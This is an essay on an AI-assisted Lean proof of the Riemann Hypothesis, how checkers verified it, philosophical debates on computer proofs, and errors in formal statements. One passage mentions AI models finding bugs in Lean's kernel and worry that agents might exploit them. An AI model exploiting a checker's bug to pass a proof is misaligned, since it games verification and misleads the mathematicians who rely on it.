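Someone still had to choose the statement to prove. Kim Morrison, who submitted the problem to Lean Eval, gives the background in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. The problem asks for a proof that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which n points can have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, which is more than a disproof requires. Levent Alpöge had found a one-page argument that the conjecture fails for every constant C, but without a fixed δ. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* contains a complete Lean proof of that weaker result and explains that Alpöge gave up the fixed δ to use elementary ingredients, whereas the OpenAI construction uses class field towers, a piece of advanced number theory. Building such theory in Lean probably accounts for much of the larger proof's length.

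### What Alpöge brought to the Riemann Hypothesis

Four months later, on 20 November 2026, Alpöge himself announced the most extreme case so far, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He is a number theorist at Anthropic and a former junior fellow at Harvard.

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ... Mathematicians extend this function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at the negative even numbers, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

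Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root is counted. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, but if each root counts three times, it has at most 4. Stepanov therefore built a polynomial with a root of high multiplicity at each point he wanted to count, which gave him a sharp upper limit on the number of points. Differentiating identifies repeated roots, since a triple root is also a root of the first and second derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge needed a substitute for multiplicity.

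He had already seen two different ideas work together in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for whole numbers. The substitute they arrived at is a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another on a different group of symmetries. Each lift imitates one more degree of multiplicity. Claude proposed that for a sum over primes up to X, the length of the chain should be about the square root of X. If X is one million, that is on the order of a thousand lifts.

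Reports differ on who deserves credit for the chain. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* attributes the chain to Alpöge and its length to Claude. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) attributes the whole idea to Claude. Alpöge himself says that he and Claude were led to the chain, and he credits only its length specifically to Claude.

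The chronology that Claude compiled begins on 6 October with a determinant modelled on Stepanov's argument. On 20 October Alpöge settled on a weighted sum over prime powers. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the breakthrough, a combination of several methods, to 15 November. The last entry, for 16 November, is just "GRH", for the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, as IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports. Alpöge warned that he might have to correct some of his descriptions. The record of who did what comes from the two collaborators, and outsiders can't check it as they can check the proof.

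### What he had not read or mastered

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had little command of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, on which the argument relies. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he paraphrased a machine-written summary and admitted that the summary "might make zero sense". He expected the Lean code to settle any doubt.

He had also tried to produce a prose version, but decided not to publish it after it passed 250,000 pages. Its first theorem opened with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. A text that detailed shows readers every step but gives them almost no help in finding the important ones.

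The Lean archive is no easier to read. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and practically no comments. Reading one line per second without sleeping would take 201 days. Alpöge published it four days after the final entry in his timeline, so neither he nor anyone else can have read it through. He could explain the plan and some of the ideas, but he depended on the formal proof for the rest, whereas Alexeev and Mixon could have defended their theorem without Lean.

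### What the checkers found

The statement was the only part people could easily read, and Alpöge hadn't written it. Mathlib already contained a short definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. In that definition, the hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but must have one in Lean.

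Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the archive on the day of the announcement and published a running record. The table shows the status of his checks at 22:05 UTC that evening, as reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Check | What it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Code that does not build | No errors |
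| List the axioms behind the main theorems | Missing proofs or extra assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | Identical, byte for byte |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Invalid proofs | All accepted |
| Run nanoda and con-leche on the exported proof | Reliance on a bug in Lean's kernel | Both accepted it |
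| Run lean4lean on the compiled files | The same | All accepted |
| Compare the theorems with a separate file of statements | A theorem that only resembles the real one | All matched |
| Run Lean's kernel on the exported proof | Tampering before or during the export | Still running |
| Run Comparator from start to finish | A wrong statement or an invalid proof | Still running |

Five files initially exceeded lean4lean's step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in it, but the current version accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Nanoda, written separately in Rust, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

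In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how the community turned to con-leche when he had only just created it. He had begun the work that led to it in the summer, when AI models were finding bugs in Lean's kernel and some people worried that agents might exploit them.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped test an Anthropic employee's proof. Claude ran ordinary programs that other people could run themselves, and Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and the commands. Anthropic's involvement would be a serious problem if Claude had instead judged the proof itself. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a second set of checks at the University of Waterloo, also run with Claude Code, which started from Alpöge's original archive and had the same outcome.

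On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement in which they expressed "full confidence" in the proof. They answered yes to each of Buzzard's four questions:

- **The statement:** it is Mathlib's own vetted version.
- **Compilation:** dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The match:** Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
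- **Validity:** Lean's official kernel and several other checkers had accepted the exported proof.

The last answer went slightly beyond the public record. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's kernel had not finished checking the full export in either its default mode or its stricter "paranoid" mode. The kernel stage of the Comparator run was also unfinished, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. Lean's kernel had by then accepted every file individually, and four other checkers had accepted the proof, so a late rejection would have been surprising. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

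A second proof soon made the unfinished runs much less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the same theorems that he, several colleagues and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it in paranoid mode. After five hours, all six kernels had accepted the proof and the statements matched. His computing cluster didn't allow Comparator's protective sandbox, but Sutherland ran it inside the sandbox and got the same result. So verifying the Riemann Hypothesis no longer requires anyone to complete the slowest checks of the original 17 million lines.

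### How far the result reaches

The Lean project ends with five theorems, including the Riemann Hypothesis and its analogue for all Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble the zeta function but multiply its terms by a repeating pattern. The simplest interesting one is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + ⋯, which carries information about how primes are split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Mathematicians also use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for claims about much broader families of functions. Alpöge expects his method to extend further, but the formal proof covers only the Dirichlet case.

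Others can already use these theorems without understanding their proof. Volunteers combined the main theorem with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The combined proof passed Comparator. *On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, 2026) uses the hypothesis for the function with remainders 1 and 3 to disprove one conjecture from 1988 and prove another. Both conjectures concern Chebyshev's 1853 claim that primes with remainder 3 predominate in a certain weighted count. Hardy, Littlewood and Landau showed that this claim is equivalent to the same case of the hypothesis, so Alpöge's theorem also settles that claim.

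On the day of the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute considers a prize only after a proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept the proof. Posting an archive of code on a personal website doesn't start the two-year wait.

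Anthropic, Alpöge's employer, had an obvious interest in the news, which came one day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge called the timing horrible, said he had asked the company's leadership whether he could announce, and rejected the cynical explanation. Readers may wonder whether commercial interest affected the account of how much Claude contributed, but that interest has little bearing on whether the theorem is true, because people outside the company ran the checks.

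### The search for a readable argument

Volunteers first tried to shrink the original proof by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they could remove only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Their analysis showed that the final argument takes up 6.6 percent of the code. Most of the rest builds known theory that Mathlib lacked.

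Sernau instead unfolded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for shortcuts across it, and then folded it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave direction and advice. The team also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines with a guide, but cautioned that no mathematician had read the whole proof and that no paper accompanied it.

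Michael Rubinstein, the number theorist behind the Waterloo checks, has drafted a guide to only the zeta function case of the argument, with help from Claude and two other AI tools. The draft grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright.

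Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, isolated the first part of this reasoning in a six-page note on 2 December, written with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the argument. Holtz defines a weighted sum over primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if a certain average of these samples doesn't grow too fast. A single zero off the line would make the sum swing upwards enough to break the limit. She doesn't prove that the average stays within the limit, which is the hardest part and needs the theta lifts.

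By early December, a patient mathematician could follow why the main inequality implies the Riemann Hypothesis, but everyone still relied on Lean to check the inequality itself.

### Whose insight the result needed

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours. The community accepted Alpöge's proof in a day, even though Alpöge presumably understood his 17 million lines far less well than Masullo understood his draft.

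In the other cases, too, the source of the mathematical insight did not affect the checkers' verdicts. Alexeev and Mixon had the insight themselves, Tao took his from an existing page, and a model given only the question produced the unit-distance construction.

Alpöge's proof may still have needed his insight. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Nobody has shown whether Claude would have proved the Riemann Hypothesis from a single prompt. Alpöge's reputation probably helped too, because false proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and dozens of people might not have lent their computers to an unknown author. However, the joint statement doesn't mention his reputation as a reason to believe the result.

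Acceptance did depend on people understanding what the theorem stated. Number theorists had confirmed, before Alpöge's proof existed, that Mathlib's few lines express Riemann's conjecture. For the unit-distance problem, someone had to notice that either of two theorems could be presented as refuting Erdős, and decide which one to ask for.

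## Checking a proof and understanding it

People who rely on a theorem without having read its proof still understand something about it, since they know what it claims. There is more to understand than that, and a small theorem is enough to show the differences. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n²; for example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². A person may have any of these:

- A grasp of the statement: knowing what the theorem claims well enough to say what would refute it. Here, a single n with a different sum would do.
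- A grasp of the strategy: knowing the plan of the proof. The usual plan adds one odd number at a time. If the first n odd numbers sum to n², the next one, 2n + 1, should raise the sum to (n + 1)².
- The ability to follow any given step. The main step here is n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², which takes only school algebra.
- An explanation of why the theorem holds. Arrange n² dots in a square. To get the next larger square, add n dots along the bottom, n along one side and one in the corner. The odd numbers are the L-shaped borders of growing squares.

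The algebra proves the theorem without the picture, but the picture suggests related results. Someone who has seen it may wonder about cubes and find that the corresponding shells contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, which sum to 64, or 4³.

People can understand a proof in one way but not in another. Tao followed the steps of his magma proof without understanding its strategy, while Alpöge knew the plan of his proof but could not have followed every step.

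A machine check replaces only the work of following the steps. Someone still has to understand the statement to know what the kernel has accepted, and the check doesn't provide a strategy or an explanation. Mathematicians used to rely on both as evidence that a proof was correct. A referee who couldn't verify every line of a long paper would ask whether the plan was plausible and whether the result fitted with what was already known. A checked proof doesn't need this evidence, so strategy and explanation must be valuable for other reasons.

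### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers began to argue about this because of the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour.

To prove the four colour theorem, suppose it is false and take the smallest map that needs five colours. No country in it can have exactly three neighbours. If one did, you could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. Mathematicians call a pattern reducible if it cannot appear in this smallest map. If every map must contain some pattern from a list, and every pattern on the list is reducible, then the smallest five-colour map cannot exist.

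Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof of this kind in 1879 that needed only four cases. It convinced mathematicians for over a decade, according to Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2023). In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that Kempe's argument failed for a country with five neighbours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a proof in 1976 by listing more than a thousand patterns and using a computer to show that each was reducible. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the result, listeners over 40 couldn't believe that a computer proof was correct, while those under 40 couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

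In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts this proof has changed what "proof" means. His argument has four steps, in the reconstruction that Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, give:

1. Proofs in the traditional sense convince people, are formalizable and are surveyable, which means that a person can read them through and follow them as a whole.
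2. The Appel–Haken proof is convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Confidence in the computer rests on empirical facts about the machine and its program. Running the program is therefore a kind of experiment.
4. So the four-colour theorem is the first that people know only a posteriori, that is, partly from experience and not by reasoning alone. Mathematics becomes open to the kind of error that experiments have, and "proof" has a new sense.

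Secco and Pereira find that Tymoczko uses "surveyable" ambiguously, sometimes to mean that a proof can be taken in at a glance and sometimes that it can be checked step by step. They borrow better terms from the philosopher Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can verify each step, and globally surveyable if someone can see why the steps suffice for the theorem. Lean's editor helps with the first by displaying what any line of a 17-million-line proof accomplishes, but that doesn't help anyone see why the lines together prove the theorem.

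Formalizability also works against surveyability, with or without computers, because spelling out more of a proof's steps makes it longer and harder to read. Tymoczko conceded that a full printout of the computer's work would be of little use to mathematicians.

### Memory, testimony and machines

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense if a weaker colleague can't follow it. On Teller's view, the same is true of a proof that a computer constructs by ordinary methods and nobody can follow. Worries about errors give us reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but they don't create a new concept of proof.

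Teller seems right about the concept, but people still need grounds for believing that a correct proof exists. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that calculation has always been partly empirical. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper depends on eyesight and concentration. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but he didn't think this made it less certain, since a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's. The proof's history supports him, because the error that a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found in the 1980s was in the part that people had worked out by hand. Appel and Haken maintained that the error did not affect the result.

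Tyler Burge replies by comparing testimony to memory. By the last line of a 200-line proof, a reader no longer has the first line in mind and only remembers having confirmed it. Yet we don't usually conclude that the theorem rests on empirical evidence about the reader's memory. As Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge holds that memory in a deduction only preserves what the reader has already established and adds nothing to the justification. Burge thinks that hearing something from another person can work the same way.

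Burge also holds that people can have a warrant for a belief without being able to cite reasons for it, which he calls an entitlement, according to a review of *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), a listener is entitled by default to rely on their own understanding of what they hear and on the rationality of the source, although evidence can defeat both entitlements. In 1998 Burge extended the account to computer proofs. If he is right, a mathematician could know the four-colour theorem a priori by relying on a computer.

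The account of default trust suits some machines better than others. Trusting a proof by default makes sense if a coherent argument suggests a competent author, but language models have made coherence a weaker sign of competence. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, whereas AI arguments look convincing whether or not they are right. This is a good reason not to trust a proof by default when an AI system has written it in prose.

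People don't have to trust a kernel by default, because they can test it against other checkers. Tymoczko would have stressed that such tests are empirical, but few mathematicians have comparable evidence that their own memory is reliable. Whether the resulting knowledge counts as a priori matters for the philosophy of mathematics, but it makes little difference to whether anyone should believe the theorem.

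### Proof as a social process

Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that a proof on paper establishes little by itself. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, where a mistake is likely to cause trouble. They used this argument against software verification, concluding that people could never come to believe proofs about programs in the same way, because such proofs are so long and dull that nobody would read, retell, simplify or reuse them.

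Lipton himself believed Appel and Haken for social reasons. In a blog post, *the four color theorem* (2009), he admitted that he had no first-hand knowledge of the proof. But he knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he liked that Haken credited earlier mathematicians with four-fifths of the work, writing that "someone like that deserves to be right."

Social scrutiny has a mixed record. A reviewer noticed a serious gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but Kempe's mistake went unnoticed for eleven years. Reviewers of a proof of the Kepler conjecture could not finish checking it or certify it as a whole. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998, combining hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Twelve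 referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and declared themselves "99 percent" sure, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts.

Hales decided to have a computer check everything. His Flyspeck project ran from January 2003 to August 2014. According to figures he gave in The Indian Express, it took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

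Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant now called Rocq. Readers of Appel and Haken's earlier proof had to trust programs written for that one problem, though Appel told sceptics they could write their own programs to repeat the calculation. Gonthier proved inside the proof assistant that his calculation does what the argument requires. His readers have to trust only the general-purpose system, which people test every day by using it in other projects.

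De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that hardly anyone would read such proofs, but wrong that this would stop people from believing them. Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. Instead of scrutinizing the proof itself, they discussed the definitions, wrote rival checkers and repeated each other's runs. Passing the kernel's check does not bring about the rest of the social process, in which colleagues simplify a proof, retell it and find new uses for it.

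### Lean as a guide through the jungle

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist in Bonn, asked the Lean community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. It belongs to an attempt to rebuild parts of analysis on more algebraic foundations. Scholze had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had small doubts about it. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to check his reasoning.

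Johan Commelin led the team behind the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. After half a year the team had confirmed the part of the proof that worried Scholze most, and it finished in July 2022. The proof needed only minor corrections. The team verified the proof and even simplified it "without fully understanding" it, as Lean's developers put it in their slides.

A contributor to a Lean project can prove a lemma without knowing what it is for. If someone replaces a definition with a simpler one, Lean reports every later step that no longer works. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle" of the proof.

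Even Scholze came to understand his proof better through the formalization. He had devised the strategy and could follow the steps, but he wrote in June 2021 that when he issued the challenge, he had not understood why the argument worked. To prove one standard lemma, the team had to formalize some convex geometry, and this made him realise that the key move turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers.

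These people wrote the Lean code themselves and talked to Scholze as they went. If a group of AI agents had written it in a week, he would have been certain sooner but might have missed the insight.

### An oracle that answers "proved" or "not proved"

A hypothetical machine takes a formal statement and answers "proved" if a proof exists and "not proved" otherwise. Its users understand the statement but receive only this answer. At a Stanford symposium in spring 2026, the Fields medallist Michael Freedman considered a similar case, in which mathematicians receive verified certificates for results they care about but do not understand. He compared the arrival of such certificates to "space aliens landing", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

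The oracle would be very useful. Engineers could rely on a formula without waiting decades for a proof. Mathematicians could avoid spending years on a false conjecture, and they could drop assumptions one at a time to find out which ones a theorem needs.

But the oracle would let people go on asking the wrong questions. Suppose a mathematician studies functions f for which f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than (x − y)². She asks whether all such functions are continuous, bounded on the whole line, and periodic. The oracle answers "proved" each time, and she seems to have the beginnings of a theory. Yet these functions are all constant. If the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into n equal parts, f changes by at most 1/n² across each part, and so by at most 1/n overall. This is true for every n, so f(0) = f(1), and the same argument works for any two points. If she had tried to prove any of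 these results herself, she would probably have noticed this and dropped the subject.

The oracle would also give no one an idea they could reuse. Kempe's proof was wrong, but Heawood used its method to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken's proof relies on some of the same ideas. A brute-force proof can also lead to new ideas. Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* reports that Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University credits Hales's work with leading to new conceptual insights, including Viazovska's results on sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions.

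Judging importance is even harder without a proof to read. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said mathematicians prized the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Someone told only that the hypothesis has been proved can't tell whether the proof required either.

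Some of the most important work doesn't begin with an open problem. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) gives the example of Bernhard Riemann, who proposed three topics for a lecture in 1853. Gauss chose the one for which Riemann was least prepared. The resulting lecture introduced the general notion of a manifold, which Einstein's theory of general relativity later needed. Avigad argues that no reinforcement-learning setup could have evaluated Riemann's choices, because their benefits were too diffuse and took too long to appear.

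### Thurston's and Tao's warnings

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, gave the classic statement of what such an oracle lacks. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he argued that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are means to that end. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, rather than much doubt that the proof was correct.

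Early in his career, Thurston rapidly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He did not believe he had exhausted it. He came to think that his papers had given people theorems without the way of thinking behind them, and when he moved on to geometry he put much more effort into sharing how he thought.

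Tao fears something similar for mathematics as a whole. In his Caltech lecture *Math 2.0* on 9 October 2026, Tao (2026) argued that the profession's institutions and incentives are based on the assumption that proofs are scarce. When they were, solving problems was a good proxy for more valuable goals. AI has now made proofs abundant, and Tao considers further "blind optimization" of problem-solving "actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not the destination. Someone who solves a problem too quickly misses what failed attempts would have taught them.

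The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* summarises Tao's view that a slow human proof has by-products such as expertise, maps of the surrounding mathematics, new directions and a record of dead ends. Practical uses also depend on these by-products. In Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao says that engineers and physicists don't read the latest research papers, so most valuable applications have to wait until a result reaches the textbooks. His test of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", which a person who got the proof from an oracle would fail because they couldn't answer the questions.

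The harm Tao describes is still mostly a forecast. Thurston's experience shows that it can happen in one field, and Tao notes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with enormous computing power. He does not want mathematicians to give up AI. In his summary of the lecture, he describes a future in which they use it to sustain their community and the understanding on which applications depend.

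### Explaining a proof after checking it

A natural reply is that mathematicians can accept a proof now and work out the explanation later. A formal proof gives them something to study, unlike the oracle's one-word answer.

In principle, a user could extract a proof even from the oracle by asking enough yes-or-no questions. The nine-line proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, has a little over 300 characters after its statement. The user could ask whether there is an acceptable Lean proof of at most 400 characters whose first character belongs to a given half of the character set. If there are 128 possible characters, seven such questions determine one of them, so fewer than 3,000 would produce a complete proof. The user could then follow every step, but would still have to work out the strategy and the explanation.

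Understanding a proof can sometimes go quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 49-page AI-written proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. A few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales starts by asking an AI system for the new ideas and the overall picture of such papers, instead of reading them directly, and then tries to fill in the details himself.

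Other attempts have gone badly. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours because he found it too complicated. In 1998, 22 years after Appel and Haken's proof, Robin Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", although he and three colleagues had by then found a simpler proof. Perhaps some theorems have no short explanation and are true only because many separate cases all happen to work out. A machine check can't show whether a theorem is one of these or has a short explanation that nobody has found yet.

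People also need a reason to do the work of explaining proofs. Tao divides mathematics into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and making it part of theory and teaching. AI and Lean mainly speed up the first two, while careers have depended largely on being the first to prove something. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, therefore proposes that universities and journals give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given to solutions of open problems. Someone who explained why the Riemann Hypothesis is true could then earn as much recognition as someone who had a proof of it checked.

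## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Explaining a checked proof is worthwhile only if the proof establishes the theorem people wanted. The kernel confirms that a proof fits its formal statement, but someone else has to judge whether that statement is the right one. Statement fidelity is the property of a formal statement that it says what people meant. It can fail in two lines of Lean, as in this example, lightly adapted from Buzzard's Xena Project post:

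```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This is false, although it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's ℕ starts at 0, whereas many people start the natural numbers at 1. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. Another counterexample is a = 0, b = c = 1 and n = 3, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Mathlib's version requires a, b and c to be nonzero.

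Buzzard's mistake would do little harm in practice. Nobody can prove a false statement if the kernel is sound, so an agent that tried would fail, and someone would look for the reason. A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. Suppose an author excludes zero correctly and then notices that c would have to be larger than a in any solution, so that it costs nothing to assume a < c. The author types this condition the wrong way round:

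```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → c < a → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is true and easy to prove. If c is smaller than a, then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so cⁿ can't equal aⁿ plus a positive number. The kernel would accept the proof, and a list of the axioms the proof uses would show nothing unusual.

No checker can catch this mistake from the file alone, because the author's intention isn't in the file. The author could write the intention down formally and have a program compare it with the original statement. But the new version might contain the same mistake, so somebody would still have to compare it with what the author meant.

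Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the difficulty is extreme even when the intention is available in prose. They measure difficulty by how many limits, one inside another, an algorithm needs to reach the right answer. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, needs one. You run the program for longer and longer and answer "no" until it stops. The answer is eventually right, though you may never know that it is. According to Bastounis and colleagues, no finite number of limits is enough to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. This result is about all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect general translator, but a reader can still check two lines of Lean by remembering that ℕ includes 0.

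### Easier questions than Erdős meant to ask

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 on the Erdős list to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, and received a complete Lean proof within hours. The proof was valid, but the problem it solved was much easier than the one mathematicians cared about.

The problem starts with a set of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtracting 1 from each and adding the reciprocals gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. If the total for a set is at least 1, can every sufficiently large number be written as a sum of distinct powers of its bases?

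It matters a great deal whether 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ count as powers. If they do, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, … Let x be any number on this list. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of 3 less than x add up to at least (x − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3, and the powers of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6. Together they add up to at least x − 1, so including x leaves no gap in the whole numbers that can be formed. Every positive whole number is therefore a sum of numbers on the list, using each entry at most once.

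Without the three 1s this argument fails. The list starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and the numbers 5, 6, 8 and 15 cannot be made from it. Aristotle's proof didn't address the much harder question of whether the gaps eventually stop. Tao explained soon afterwards that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. The formal statement therefore matched a text Erdős had published, but not the question he presumably had in mind.

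Problem 728 had a similar loophole. It asks for infinitely many a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by more than a certain multiple of log n. If a = n, both products are n!·b!, so the first divides the second for every b. Contributors to the Erdős problems website had to work out which version Erdős had wanted before AI systems proved a version without this loophole in January 2026.

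In other cases the prose is fine but the translation is wrong. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) summarises Alexeev's report of many such errors in formal versions of Erdős problems. They included mixed-up variables, misplaced boundaries, assumptions that every mathematician makes without stating them, and reformulations that turned out to be different problems. Wu and colleagues had earlier analysed 150 failed machine translations and found that the most common fault was a definition that didn't match the intended one. Lean's defaults can also change a statement's meaning. For example, Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so 3/2 equals 1 if it treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers.

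An AI prover makes loopholes more likely to matter. A mathematician who found a one-line answer to an Erdős problem would suspect the wording, but a prover that stops when the kernel accepts a proof would not check it. Problems made easy by a misstatement are also the ones the prover will solve first.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Some other statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet, and then somebody has to read those definitions as well as the statement.

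The Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems, concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Roughly, it predicts that certain topological features of such a shape come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. Stating this precisely requires the cycle class map, which assigns a topological feature to each smaller shape. Mathlib has no such map. When Buzzard wrote his post in November, a formal statement proposed for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mistake in any of the relevant definitions could change the conjecture. If one made all the topological features zero, for instance, the conjecture would be trivially true.

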